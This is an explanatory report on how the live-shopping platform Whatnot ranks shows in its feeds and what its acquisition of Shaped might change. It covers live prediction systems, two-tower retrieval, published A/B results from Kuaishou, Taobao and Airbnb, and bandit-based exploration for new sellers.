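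Better product data can also save sellers money. Carriers charge extra when a parcel is heavier than its label states, and Whatnot says some sellers cut those charges by as much as 83% after replacing generic shipping profiles with more accurate product information. These savings are unrelated to discovery, but they give sellers a reason to fill in the fields even if they doubt it will bring them more viewers.

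For businesses that already have an online catalogue, Whatnot has built a link to Shopify, whose software runs online shops for millions of merchants. More than 70% of Whatnot sellers with a Shopify shop had trouble keeping products, stock and orders matched across both platforms, according to Whatnot figures in Retail Brew (2026). Since 29 April 2026, the link can automatically copy titles, descriptions, variants, prices and stock levels from Shopify to Whatnot. When a merchant edits a product in Shopify or sells one on Whatnot, the systems exchange updates in what Whatnot calls near real time.

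Products arrive as inactive fixed-price listings, so the merchant still has to activate them or add them to a show, and change the format to auction them. In some categories, a product with missing details can't go into a live show. This rule should improve the data Whatnot gets, though it also means some extra work for merchants.

About 30 businesses tried the Shopify link before its launch and made more than $10 million in sales, according to Modern Retail's *Live-shopping platform Whatnot taps Shopify to reach millions of merchants* (2026). That is a tiny part of Whatnot's total, and some of those sales might have happened without the link. One of the businesses, the dog-treat brand Gaines Pet, said managing stock had limited it to 10 to 12 hours of live selling a week, and it now streams for nearly 30. If other merchants do the same, Whatnot will have better data and more shows to choose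 between.

The link helps least with the goods that are hardest to recommend. A brand with 500 identical bags of dog treats already has a description, a photo and a sales history for them. Most fashion sales on Whatnot still come from independent sellers of vintage and secondhand clothes, according to Parisi, and many of those items have never been in a catalogue. For such items, Whatnot still depends on sellers to press the buttons or take the photos.

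## How does Whatnot choose which shows to display, and what could Shaped's technology change?

Whatnot runs several feeds and orders their contents in different ways. Its help pages list the main signals behind each feed but give no formulas. Suppliers, job advertisements and a talk by one of the company's engineers provide some of the missing details.

### The "For You" feed

Whatnot chooses live shows for the "For You" feed based on the user's bookmarks, the categories they follow, and interests it infers. For example, if someone follows Sports but not Basketball Cards, Whatnot infers an interest in basketball cards.

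Whatnot then ranks the shows by how likely the user is to engage with each one. The most important actions it predicts are views, bids and orders. The main inputs are information about the seller and the user's history with both that seller and the seller's top category. Someone who has watched, bid or bought in a seller's earlier shows will tend to see that seller's next one. A buyer who is new to the seller may still see the show if they often buy from others in the same category.

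These inputs describe the seller better than any particular show. If a sneaker seller holds a one-off handbag auction, the seller's top category is still sneakers, and the feed may show the auction to the wrong audience. Whatnot says show formats and product categories can also affect placement, which may correct part of the error.

The help page is undated and probably incomplete. It doesn't mention stock, for example, which Whatnot's recommendations took into account by July 2026, according to Modern Retail.

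### Followed hosts and categories

The "Followed Hosts" feed contains only shows from channels the user follows. A show can appear in several category feeds. For instance, a football card show can be in both the sports card feed and the narrower football card feed. Whatnot orders the shows in the Followed Hosts and category feeds by how much activity each channel has generated recently.

By that description, two people who open the football card feed at the same moment see the shows in the same order, whatever they have bought before. Ordering by popularity is simple and works for a user with no history. But it holds back newcomers, and it can put a popular seller first even on a night when their stock is dull.

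The category feeds may therefore have more room to improve than the "For You" feed, because even a basic personal ranking would use information they don't use now. Whatnot may already have made that change without updating its help page. Chalk, which supplies Whatnot's feature software, says all of Whatnot's feed recommendations now use live predictions.

### How three predictions become one order

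A user may be more likely to watch one show but more likely to buy something in another, so a system has to combine its predictions to decide which show goes first. One way is to multiply each predicted chance by a weight and add up the results. For example, a view could have a weight of 1, a bid 5 and an order 20. These weights are invented, because Whatnot hasn't published its method.

| Show | Chance of a view | Chance of a bid | Chance of an order | Score |
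|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.90 |
| B, after selling out | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.40 |

Show A's score is 0.30 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.010 × 20, or 0.70. Show B scores 0.90 and ranks first, although the user is less likely to watch it. Views and bids contribute 0.50 to each show's score, so B's lead comes entirely from orders.

The choice of weights can change which show ranks first. If all three were 1, A would lead by 0.35 to 0.28. Two companies could use identical predictions but display different feeds if one wanted long viewing sessions and the other wanted immediate sales.

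If B then sells the last pair of sneakers in the user's size, the user might still watch, so the chance of a view stays at 0.20. But the chance of a bid falls to 0.02 and the chance of an order to 0.005. B's score drops to 0.40, so A should go first.

Until the system has the new stock data, it keeps B at the top. Suppose 200 similar users open the app every minute, and each considers only the first show. With a five-minute delay, 1,000 users see B and place about five orders, whereas they would have placed about ten with A. With a one-minute delay, only 200 see B, and the loss is about one order. Real users scroll, so the true loss would be smaller, but it would still grow with the delay.

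### Ten billion predictions a night

For much of Whatnot's growth, its ranking system made predictions in advance. According to Chalk, it produced more than 10 billion every night, each for one user and one show. The advantage of this approach is that a slow model can run for hours overnight, and the app only has to look up the predictions the next day.

The system wasted much of that work. Ten billion predictions could score 2,000 shows for each of 5 million users. If only a million of those users opened the app the next day, four-fifths of the predictions would go unused. Chalk says Whatnot computed trillions of scores it never used, which is plausible, since 10 billion a night adds up to a trillion in 100 nights.

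Predicting on request doesn't necessarily take less computing. If that million users each loaded the feed five times a day, scoring 2,000 shows each time would also take 10 billion daily predictions, but all of them would be for people who had just opened the app.

New sellers suffered more directly because an overnight run can score only the sellers and shows already in the data. Someone who joined in the morning was not scored until the next run.

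The old system also couldn't use taps or viewing from the current session, so a sports card buyer who spent the evening in plant shows would keep seeing sports card shows until the next day. In the example above, B's score would stay at 0.90 until the next overnight run.

Faithful Alabi, a Whatnot engineer, said the company needed to reflect what was happening "right now—not 12 hours ago". Predictions replaced once a day are also 12 hours old on average, if users open the app evenly around the clock. If the daily run finished early in the morning, most evening shoppers would have had older predictions than that.

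As Whatnot grew, the overnight run also failed to keep up with the number of users. By the time Whatnot replaced it, only about 90% of them were getting a personalised feed. Chalk doesn't describe what the other 10% got, but a list of popular shows would be the obvious substitute.

### From opening the app to getting a feed

Whatnot's current system chooses which shows to display only once a user opens the app. A sneaker collector, for example, might lose an auction at 8:10 and return to the feed a few minutes later.

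First, the app sends a request to Whatnot's servers, which fetch a list of live and upcoming shows. Upcoming shows can't appear in the "For You" feed, so probably either the same process also supplies other feeds or a later step removes the upcoming shows.

Next, Chalk's software computes the features for each pairing of the collector with a show. Some are based on events from the past few minutes or hours, such as the lost auction, and others on stored history, such as whether the collector has bought from the show's seller before. One request can involve tens of thousands of features, or about a megabyte of data. With 30,000 features and 3,000 shows, the model gets an average of ten features per show.

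The model then scores every show on the list, and the app receives the ordered feed. The whole process takes less than 150 milliseconds, according to Chalk.

Whatnot can score so many shows because only about 3,000 are live at once on average. With that few, it hardly needs the fast, crude shortlist that a catalogue of millions requires. It would need one to rank individual products, because if each show had 180 items to sell, there would be 540,000 items.

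Engineers define each feature once, and the software uses that definition both to train the model and to make live predictions. This prevents a common error, in which the two definitions differ. For example, if the training data counted giveaway entries as bids but the live system didn't, the model would underestimate many users' interest, and engineers might struggle to find out why.

The length of time a feature covers also affects how quickly the feed can adapt. When Chalk wrote its account in 2025, Whatnot had features that looked back over one hour and was moving toward one minute. Suppose a buyer bids once a minute, on sneakers for 55 minutes and then on coins for five. A one-hour count contains 55 sneaker bids and five coin bids, even if the software updates it instantly, while a one-minute count contains only coin bids. But a single stray bid can dominate the shorter count, so a good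 model would use both.

### How much do Chalk's figures establish?

Chalk published these comparisons to sell its software:

| Measure | Overnight system | Live system |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start delay | About 24 hours | Less than 1 hour |
| Prediction latency | About 24 hours | About 150 milliseconds |
| Users with a personalised feed | About 90% | 99.9% |
| Time to develop a new version | Weeks | Days |

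The second row is misleading because it compares the old system's freshness with the new system's response time. The old system could presumably also return its stored predictions quickly, so a fair comparison would give both measures for each system.

The first row is a better measure of the change, though the remaining delay of up to an hour is hard to reconcile with instant predictions. One likely reason is that the model can score a new seller immediately but has little data to use until some activity reaches its features. The delay may also have fallen since 2025. Verrilli told Modern Retail in July 2026 that Whatnot could update a model's features "at the minute level".

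The increase from 90% to 99.9% cut the share of users without a personalised feed from one in ten to one in a thousand. But the users who gained one may have been mostly new or occasional users, about whom Whatnot had little data, so their feeds may not have been much better than a list of popular shows.

Chalk's numbers are good evidence that Whatnot fixed an engineering problem. Chalk also says the new system improved Whatnot's commercial performance, but it gives no figures for sales, bids or returning buyers.

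### Whatamix, the framework behind the feeds

Whatnot needs feeds in several places, including the main list of shows and lists of products. To avoid repeating a lot of work for each one, it developed Whatamix, a framework for assembling feeds from reusable steps. Jared Casale, a machine learning engineer at Whatnot, described the framework in *Whatamix* (2024), a proposal for a conference talk.

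Whatamix represents a feed as a graph, in which arrows link each step to the steps that use its results. One step might fetch shows, another might run a model on them, and a third might blend the results with other content. Whatamix treats both shows and product listings as "feed entities", so engineers can use the same scoring step for both. A whole feed can also be an item in another feed, such as a row of products that scrolls sideways between shows.

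The software works out the full graph before it runs anything, so it can run independent steps at the same time. If one step takes 30 milliseconds to fetch shows from followed sellers and another takes 40 to fetch popular shows, the user waits 40 milliseconds rather than 70.

Whatamix also makes experiments easier. It can give different users different versions of a feed without engineers writing special rules into every step. It attaches an identifier to each ranking request, so when a user buys something, Whatnot can trace the purchase back to the feed that led to it.

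According to Casale, a step that is too general needs complicated settings, while one that is too specific works in only one feed. His team tried to build steps that were clearly useful in two or three places, and sometimes wrote a rough version first.

Slow steps were another problem, because the whole feed slows down when Whatamix waits longer for a model to respond. The engineers therefore let Whatamix carry on with default values for less important steps. This keeps the app working, but a feed can then arrive on time with some of its personal information missing, which response time alone wouldn't reveal.

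By 2024, Whatamix served five of Whatnot's main feeds and other recommendation features. A Whatnot job advertisement, saved on another site by May 2026, still referred applicants to the company's articles about Whatamix. The system was therefore probably still in use when Shaped's engineers arrived in July.

### Shaped's four steps

Shaped's software also builds feeds in separate steps. Murrell described four of them on Product Hunt when the company launched ShapedQL: retrieve, filter, score and reorder.

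Retrieval usually combines several sources because each misses something. A list of popular items misses new ones, and a list of the newest items includes many that nobody wants. Other sources find items that the same people tend to buy or that match a keyword. According to Shaped, the aim is to cut millions of items to about 500 to 1,000 without losing the best ones.

Filtering removes items that break a fixed rule, such as products that are out of stock or more than 50 miles away. Shaped recommends applying filters that take little compute even before retrieval, so that the slower steps process fewer items. For example, a food delivery app can drop every closed restaurant before matching restaurants to the customer's tastes.

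In the scoring step, customers can combine several models and goals into a single score, much as in the example with shows A and B. The reordering step then adds variety, which helps when the five highest-scoring shows are all selling the same Pokémon set.

Developers describe these steps in ShapedQL, a variant of SQL, the standard database query language. They specify what the feed should contain, and Shaped's software turns the query into a working system. Murrell said some teams had replaced more than 2,000 lines of code with about 30.

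That saving matters less to Whatnot than to an ordinary customer. The customer can write 30 lines because Shaped's engineers maintain the complicated software underneath. Whatnot now employs those engineers, so it pays for that maintenance as well as for writing the 30 lines. It also already has Whatamix, which lets its engineers assemble feeds from reusable steps.

Shaped's system for releasing new models may be more useful. A new model first runs on real requests for about 30 minutes without affecting what users see. It then serves a small share of users for about another 30 minutes, and Shaped completes the release only if click rates and technical measures look good. This can catch a broken model before it does much damage. But half an hour is too short to show whether buyers ask for refunds or come back, so Whatnot would still need longer A/B tests to choose between models that work.

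### How the two-tower model matches users and shows

One of the main retrieval methods in Shaped's guide is the two-tower model, which turns each user and each item into a vector, or list of numbers. One neural network, or "tower", produces the user's vector, and another produces the item's. The score is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

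In an invented example, each vector has two numbers. The first roughly represents an interest in sneakers and the second an interest in coins. A user has the vector (0.9, 0.2), a sneaker show has (0.8, 0.1) and a coin show has (0.1, 0.9).

- The sneaker show scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.
- The coin show scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

The sneaker show scores much higher. If the user then spends an hour bidding on coins, the model might change the user's vector to (0.3, 0.9), which would lower the sneaker show's score to 0.33 and raise the coin show's to 0.84.

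In a real model, the numbers don't have such neat meanings, and there are more of them. Snap's *Embedding-based Retrieval with Two-Tower Models in Spotlight* (2023) describes a system that uses 128 numbers for each viewer and each short video. Training adjusts both towers to give high scores to pairs of a viewer and a video that the viewer liked or watched for a long time. It uses videos that other people watched as counterexamples. Before Snap added these, the system often suggested videos from the wrong country or in the wrong language.

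The method is fast because the item tower can compute item vectors in advance. When a user arrives, the system only has to compute the user's vector and find the items that score highest with it. Scoring 3,000 live shows, with 128 numbers each, would take 384,000 multiplications, which is trivial for a modern computer. With millions of items, engineers use an index that finds close matches without checking every item.

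A two-tower model can also help with cold start, because the item tower can produce a vector for a new seller's first show from its category, title and pictures before anyone has watched it. The vector will be poor if those details are missing, as they often are on Whatnot.

Computing vectors in advance brings back the problem of old data. Shaped says item vectors can come from a large job that runs daily or weekly, which is too infrequent for a show that starts and ends the same evening. Snap updates its video vectors much more often than its viewer vectors, which it recomputes every few hours. If Whatnot recomputed viewer vectors that often, the user in the example could still have the old vector after an hour of coin auctions, and the sneaker show would still rank first.

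Another drawback of separating the towers is that neither can directly use a fact that connects the two sides, such as "this user bought from this seller last week". Whatnot counts that kind of history among its most important signals. A two-tower model is therefore better at finding plausible shows than at ranking them, which a slower model can do afterwards using the shared history.

According to Rockset, Whatnot was already using vectors to represent buyers and sellers in 2023, and its recommendation service searched them while filtering by other details. Shaped might improve Whatnot's vectors or update them more often.

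### What could Shaped change?

Neither company has published a design for integrating Shaped's technology, so outsiders can only infer the likely gains from how the two companies' systems worked before the sale.

A quicker response is probably the least important change. Shaped aimed for a typical response time of 30 milliseconds, and AlleyWatch reports that Shaped responds in under 50. Even if Shaped's software cut Whatnot's 150 milliseconds to 30, the feed would arrive only 0.12 seconds sooner. The actual gain may be smaller, because the companies may be timing different parts of the work. Fuentes had already reported less than 50 milliseconds with Rockset in 2023.

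Fresher data could matter more, especially for products that sell out in seconds, but Shaped may not be the main source of it. In early 2026, before the purchase, Whatnot was advertising for an engineer to build feature pipelines with delays under a second. Murrell told Product Hunt users that Shaped's tools for defining features were "limited at the moment". Chalk's software already does that job for Whatnot at large scale, so Whatnot has little reason to replace it with Shaped's version soon.

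Shaped's engineers could instead update the models themselves more often. A model trained last week can use a bid from the past minute, but it applies last week's patterns to it. If buyers of one toy suddenly start wanting another, the model can't learn the new connection until it is retrained. Some companies retrain daily and others several times a day, according to Shaped's guide to retraining. Whatnot hasn't said how often it retrains its models.

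Whatnot could also plausibly gain better models. At Meta, Murrell led a team that worked on ranking videos for Instagram Reels and ads, and he created PyTorchVideo, a set of tools for building video models. That experience could help Whatnot recognise items that sellers hold up but haven't named in the listing. But neither company has announced such a project, and knowing how to build video models is far from enough to run them on thousands of live shows at once.

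Shaped also has software for exploration, which uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that tries several options and gradually favours those that do well. Shaped used it to tune a feed's settings, and its engineers could adapt the idea to give new sellers a trial audience. Whatnot had already started work on exploration before the deal. Its *Software Engineer, Discovery (Feed)* (2026), a job advertisement from March, sought someone to lead that work and help small sellers and new categories grow.

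Whatnot had already begun work on most of the obvious improvements. Shaped's main contribution may be nearly a dozen more people to do that work, along with models and tools that save them some time.

Whatnot could start using Shaped's technology without replacing its own system. Murrell said that many customers first used Shaped to reorder results from a search system they already had. Whatnot could similarly add one of Shaped's models to Whatamix as a new scoring step. It could then run an A/B test against the current model, using the same shows and features, to find out whether the new model was better.

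## How much do more up-to-date recommendations improve results?

Whatnot hasn't published sales results for Shaped's technology or for its own earlier move from overnight to live predictions, so the best evidence comes from companies that have published tests of similar changes. For live video, much of that evidence comes from engineers at Kuaishou.

Whatnot already updates its features within minutes but hasn't said how often it retrains its models, so tests of faster retraining are especially relevant to it.

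### Kuaishou cuts an hour's delay to 30 seconds

Kuaishou trains its live model continuously on examples of what users did after the app displayed a broadcast. At first, the system waited an hour before turning a user's actions into examples. *Ensure Timeliness and Accuracy* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes two upgrades that cut the wait to five minutes and then to 30 seconds.

As at Twitch, a short wait produces some false labels, because users may act later. Five minutes after a broadcast appeared on screen, only about 86% of click labels and 80% of follow labels were correct.

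The 30-second version avoids this problem. It reports a click or follow almost at once, but waits until the user leaves the broadcast to record that one didn't happen. Kuaishou's feed mixes broadcasts with short videos, so minutes can pass between the system choosing a broadcast and the user scrolling to it. To address this second delay, the engineers made the new version choose again every 30 seconds until the user gets there.

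Kuaishou compared each upgrade with the previous version in a four-day A/B test on two pages of its app. Click-through rate is the share of displayed broadcasts that users click.

| Upgrade | Click-through rate | New follows |
|---|---|---|
| One hour to five minutes | +9.5% to +13.7% | +5.7% to +6.1% |
| Five minutes to 30 seconds | +6.8% to +8.3% | +2.8% to +3.7% |

These gains are large, but they shrink as the data gets fresher. Both upgrades cut the wait by a factor of ten or more, but the second upgrade's gains were 30% to 50% smaller. The second upgrade also included more accurate labels and the repeated choice of broadcast, so the shorter wait alone probably contributed even less.

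More accurate labels seem to improve predictions. When the engineers tested four models on past data, cutting the wait from an hour to five minutes improved most predictions but made one model worse at predicting likes and another slightly worse at predicting follows. The 30-second version, which used corrected labels, gave the best results for all four models.

Liang and colleagues don't report the number of users in the live tests or any data on gifts or purchases. Four days is also too short to tell whether users would keep clicking more once they got used to the new feed.

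### A similar upgrade with smaller gains

*Moment&Cross* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also describes a move from five minutes to 30 seconds at Kuaishou, but clicks rose much less, by 1.6% in the main app and 0.6% in Kuaishou Lite, a separate version. Watch time rose by 4.1% and 1.9% respectively.

The starting points may explain some of the difference. The older system that Cao and colleagues describe already sent the model a correction after an hour when the five-minute data had missed something a user did. Their upgrade also didn't include the repeated choice of broadcast, and the two teams may have counted clicks differently. Because similar upgrades at one company produced such different figures, no single percentage is a safe forecast for Whatnot.

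The number of gifts fell by 0.6% in the main app and 1.2% in Kuaishou Lite. Gifts, which are virtual items that viewers buy for a host, are the closest thing to a purchase in this test. Cao and colleagues call gifts an unstable measure and consider the fall normal variation.

A later Kuaishou test supports that explanation. *Foresight Prediction Enhanced Live-Streaming Recommendation* describes a system that predicts what a broadcast will contain next. In the test, the system raised the number of gifts by an estimated 2.5%, plus or minus 2.4 percentage points. If the earlier test had a similar margin of error, its 1.2% fall could easily have been chance. Even so, the earlier test provides no evidence that fresher training made viewers spend more.

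Cao and colleagues had more success increasing gifts when they gave the model each user's history of watching short videos, which make up about 90% of what the feed displays. Gifts rose by 6.9% in the main app and 8.9% in Kuaishou Lite. Some of that history was recent, so the change may also have made the data fresher, but it mainly filled gaps in the model's information about each user. Once data is only minutes old, filling such gaps may increase spending more than cutting the delay further.

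### How quickly the benefit runs out

In *Monolith* (2022), Liu, Zou and colleagues at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, tested how the benefit changes with the time between updates. They used a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks, training a model on the first five days and simulating updates at different intervals during the last two.

The test measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen ad that a user had clicked than to one the user hadn't. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

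| Time between updates | Prediction score |
|---|---|
| No updates | 79.4% |
| 5 hours | 79.66% |
| 1 hour | 79.78% |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% |

Updating every five hours produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. Going from an hour to 30 minutes added just 0.02 percentage points. Live video changes faster than advertising, so shortening the interval further probably helps more there, as Kuaishou's gains from going below five minutes suggest.

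The ByteDance engineers also ran a seven-day live test on one of the company's advertising models. Continuous training improved the prediction score by 14% to 18% over training in batches, but the engineers didn't report its effect on clicks or revenue.

### Do purchases rise as well?

Lu and colleagues' forecasting system for live shopping on Kuaishou gives more direct evidence on sales. The engineers tested its two parts against Kuaishou's existing ranking model, which was already large and sophisticated. The 30-second activity counts and forecasts of those counts raised the value of sales by 0.86%, and the product forecasts raised it by 0.64%.

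Much of the benefit may come from knowing what is happening now, with forecasts adding a little more. The system predicted the next product's category correctly 29.3% of the time, compared with 24.1% for repeating the last category. In a test on past data, replacing the activity forecast with a recent average kept more than half of the improvement in predicting clicks.

By the fourth 30-second step, the forecasts had become less accurate and no longer improved click predictions, so the working version looks 90 seconds ahead instead of the two and a half minutes in the paper's main description. Whatnot could copy the activity counts more easily than the product forecasts, because it can count bids without knowing what the seller is holding up.

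*SSRLive* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, tested on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, that follows the content of each broadcast. It gives every broadcast two codes. The first summarises the host's video from recent days and changes slowly. The second reflects the current content and the number of people watching. In one example, a host's first code stayed the same all day, while the second changed as views per five-minute period ranged from 92 to 773.

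Taobao used the new model for a quick scoring step between retrieval and ranking. Watch time was 3.4% higher than with the previous model, orders were 2.4% higher and the value of sales was 0.7% higher.

Those gains can't all be attributed to fresher information, because the new model's main network also had about 13 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) and needed about 17 times as much computing. On past data, the model predicted orders less well without the second code, but that version still received current information about each broadcast in another form. The comparison therefore measures the usefulness of the code rather than of fresh data.

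Here are the sales results from the two platforms:

| Change | Orders | Value of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, activity counts and forecasts | +1.07% | +0.86% |
| Kuaishou, product forecasts | +0.77% | +0.64% |
| Taobao, new scoring model | +2.36% | +0.72% |

In all three cases, orders rose more than the value of sales, so the average order value fell, by about 0.1% to 0.2% at Kuaishou and 1.6% at Taobao. If the same happened on Whatnot, sellers would have more parcels to pack and would pay the fixed 30-cent processing fee more often for each dollar of sales.

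### Why clicks are a poor guide to sales

Kuaishou's product forecasts raised orders by 0.77% but the click-through rate by only 0.06%. Clicks can also rise without a clear rise in sales. *Suggest, complement, inspire* (Osowska-Kurczab, Nazarko and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of new recommendations at Allegro, a large Central European marketplace. When Allegro suggested products to go with the one on screen, clicks in the mobile app rose by 1.6%, but sales value per visit rose by only 0.09%, too little to distinguish from chance.

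Clicks can also rise because an app displays more live video. For nearly a month, Kuaishou tested *OneLive*, a new system that updates its analysis of each broadcast's content using the latest 30 seconds of video. Clicks on broadcasts in the main app rose by 1.7%, but about three-quarters of that increase came from displaying 1.3% more broadcasts. The click-through rate rose by only 0.4%. Kuaishou can display more broadcasts by displaying fewer short videos, but Whatnot can't do this in its "For You" feed, which already consists entirely of live shows.

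### Airbnb replaces a nightly update

Airbnb's test isolates the effect of fresher data better than most of the live-video experiments, although homes for rent change much more slowly than live shows. *The guest journey, updated in real time*, by Hou, Han and colleagues, describes a model that turns each guest's searches, viewed listings and past bookings into a compact summary for ranking search results. Airbnb used to update these summaries overnight, so they could be nearly two days old. It now updates them within well under a minute of a guest's action, often within 10 to 30 seconds.

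The engineers used the same model to produce the summaries but changed how soon it ran. On past data, a standard measure of ranking quality improved by 1.67%. In live A/B tests, bookings that guests didn't later cancel rose by about a third of a percent, or one extra booking for every 300. Hou and colleagues don't say how long the tests ran or how many guests took part.

That is a small gain for removing almost two days of delay. One likely reason is that a guest who searches for Lisbon, four people and the first week of May has already told Airbnb the most important facts, however old the summary is. A buyer who opens Whatnot's feed without searching gives no such clues, so recent activity could matter more there.

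Yan argues in *Real-time Machine Learning For Recommendations* that most services can manage with recommendations updated daily. Yan expects real-time updates to help when someone has a new, temporary goal, such as a regular clothes shopper who suddenly needs a computer monitor. They also help with new customers, since a service can learn from the first click. Both situations are common on Whatnot, where a collector may want a particular card for one evening and the company is spending heavily to attract new buyers.

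Yan cites tests at the Chinese technology company Tencent in which real-time recommendation systems raised click-through rates in online shopping by 6% to 18%. The tests measured clicks, so the effect on sales could have been much smaller.

### What a small gain is worth

Whatnot would keep only its fees on any extra sales. The table applies its standard 8% commission to gains of different sizes over a baseline of $8 billion in yearly sales, roughly the 2025 total.

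| Increase in sales | Extra goods sold per year | Commission at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33%, similar to Airbnb's bookings | $26 million | $2.1 million |
| 0.72%, the same as Taobao's sales | $58 million | $4.6 million |
| 1% | $80 million | $6.4 million |

The table leaves out processing fees and the lower commission rates for large sellers. At the pace of sales in the first half of 2026, every figure in it would at least double.

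These sums are small for a company worth $20 billion but large compared with the cost of a team of a dozen. If each member cost Whatnot $400,000 a year, the team would cost $4.8 million. A 0.72% gain would nearly cover that at 2025 sales and would cover it almost twice over at the 2026 pace. Whatnot would also have to pay for extra computing and recover what it spent on Shaped.

A gain this small is hard to detect because spending varies so much between users. Suppose the standard deviation of spending per user is five times the average, which is plausible if most users buy nothing and a few spend thousands. A common rule of thumb then gives 16 × 5² ÷ 0.0072², or about 7.7 million, as the number of users an A/B test needs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.72% increase. Detecting a 5% increase would take only 160,000 per group.

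Engineers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for what each user spent before the test. Still, Kuaishou, with about 400 million daily users, can measure improvements that Whatnot might never be able to distinguish from chance, even if they are worthwhile.

### How far do these results apply to Whatnot?

Only one person can win a vintage jacket auctioned on Whatnot, even if a better feed sends 1,000 more people to the show. By contrast, a host can accept any number of gifts, and in ordinary live shopping, a Kuaishou seller with plenty of identical coats can sell them to many viewers at once.

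More viewers could still raise the price, just as a pre-bid can. If a new bidder pushes the price of the jacket from $18 to $25, the number of orders stays the same, but the value of the sale rises by nearly 40%. But the new bidder may have left another show, where the price could now be lower. This movement between shows also makes an ordinary A/B test less reliable.

Companies also choose which tests to publish. All the live-video systems described above were good enough for Kuaishou or Taobao to adopt, and failed attempts rarely become papers. Even among real improvements, those with lucky test results are more likely to look worth publishing. The published gains are therefore probably larger than those from a typical attempt.

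Many of the papers also omit details needed to judge their results. For comparison, *UGR* (2026) describes a test on Taobao's main product feed that lasted more than 14 days and covered at least 5% of the feed's traffic. The engineers changed the ranking model but not the steps after it. The value of sales rose by 2.1%, more than in any of the live-shopping tests above, but the engineers were trying to improve the model, not to provide fresher data.

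Some companies also overstate their results. In its content-forecasting paper, Kuaishou says the system significantly improved its core measures, including watch time. But the margin of error for watch time ranged from a 0.09% fall to a 0.82% rise, so the system may not have increased it.

Outsiders can check some of this work with the data that Guo and colleagues released, which contains 35 million interactions with live broadcasts. Researchers can use it to compare how well models predict what users did, but not to find out what the same users would have bought from a different feed, so the evidence on sales still depends on the companies.

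How much Whatnot can gain depends mostly on how up to date its recommendations already are. Airbnb increased bookings by a third of a percent by removing nearly two days of delay from its features, and Whatnot had already made a similar change before it bought Shaped. Cutting the delay further, from minutes to seconds, would probably raise Whatnot's sales by well under 1%. Faster retraining could bring more than that if Whatnot still retrains its models only once a day, because Kuaishou's largest gains in clicks came from upgrades it began when it was already training on hour-old data.

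## How can recommendations serve the next sale without harming buyers and sellers?

The balance Murrell described between a buyer's next purchase and the marketplace's long-term health is hard to achieve because a feed that always puts the most likely sale first collects almost no data on the sellers it leaves out.

### How new sellers get stuck

Suppose a feed ranks two sellers by how often a visit to their show ends in an order. The established seller has had 20 orders in 1,000 visits, or 2%. The new seller would sell to 4% of visitors, but the system doesn't have the data to show that yet.

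After ten visits, there is a 66% chance that the new seller still has no orders (0.96 multiplied by itself ten times). The system then estimates the seller's rate at 0% and puts the established seller first, even though the new seller is twice as good. If users consider only the first show, the new seller gets no more visits, so the estimate never changes, however fresh the data is.

Thompson sampling, a multi-armed bandit algorithm, avoids this problem by keeping a range of plausible rates for each seller. Each time a user opens the feed, the system draws one rate at random from each seller's range and ranks the sellers by those draws.

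Engineers often describe the range with a Beta distribution, whose two numbers roughly count visits with an order and visits without one. If every seller starts at Beta(1,49), the system treats a newcomer as if they had already had one order in 50 visits. Each real visit adds one to the matching number, and the estimated rate is the first number divided by the sum of both.

- A new seller with 1 order in 10 visits moves to Beta(2,58), so the estimate is 2 ÷ 60, or 3.3%.
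- An established seller with 20 orders in 1,000 visits moves to Beta(21,1029), so the estimate is 21 ÷ 1,050, or 2.0%.

The new seller's record is 10%, but one order in ten visits could easily be luck, so the starting numbers pull the estimate down. The estimate is also much less certain than the established seller's, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points compared with 0.4. One draw for the new seller might be 1% and the next 6%, while the established seller's draws stay close to 2%.

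This uncertainty gives a newcomer some exposure even after a bad start:

| New seller's record | Estimated rate | Chance of ranking above the established seller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 order in 10 visits | 3.3% | 67% |
| No orders in 10 visits | 1.7% | 31% |
| No orders in 100 visits | 0.7% | 6% |

In the second row, Thompson sampling puts the new seller first in almost a third of feeds, whereas ranking by the estimates alone would always put that seller last. If buyers don't order, the seller's exposure shrinks without anyone having to end the trial.

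### What exploration costs

Exploration can reduce sales at first. Suppose Whatnot gave 5% of visits to newcomers who sold half as often as established sellers. Out of 100,000 visits, orders would fall 2.5%, from 2,000 to 1,950. That drop is larger than the increase in sales value in any of the live-shopping tests at Kuaishou and Taobao.

Companies can limit the loss by exploring only among plausible choices. Yan's *Bandits for Recommender Systems* reports that when Spotify tested explanations for its music recommendations, it first selected the 100 most relevant items and then explored among those. Whatnot could similarly try out a new coin seller with coin buyers rather than with everyone.

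Live auctions need several viewers at the same time. If ten people arrive at random during a three-hour show and each stays ten minutes, the seller averages about half a viewer at a time, and a bidder usually has no rival. If they arrived together, they could bid against each other. Thompson sampling doesn't arrange that by itself, so Whatnot would have to send trial audiences in groups.

Whatnot has advertised for an engineer to lead its exploration work, so it seems willing to accept some cost. How much cost is worthwhile depends on how many new sellers stay and build an audience, and that may take months to find out.

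### Why A/B tests can mislead a marketplace

An A/B test could easily miss the benefit of exploration. If visits from the test group show that a new seller is good, the system can promote that seller to the control group too. Both groups then benefit from the discovery, but only the test group had to try unproven sellers to make it.

Competition for the same goods causes another error. Suppose Whatnot has 100 one-off items that would all sell anyway. It gives half of its users a new feed, which helps them find the items sooner. They buy 55 and the control group buys 45, so the new feed appears to increase orders by 22%. But when Whatnot gives the feed to everyone, it still sells 100 items.

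Auction prices complicate this further. Suppose the new feed brings in a bidder who raises the price of a jacket from $18 to $25 but loses to a viewer in the control group, who sees the old feed. The test counts the extra $7 toward the control group, so the new feed looks worse.

The extra bidder may have left another auction. Suppose the highest bidder remaining there would pay up to $28 and the next-highest would stop at $12. The price there falls from about $25 to about $12, and the two sellers together receive $37 instead of $43. A better feed raises total sales mainly by finding buyers for goods that would otherwise go unsold or bringing in bidders who would otherwise buy nothing.

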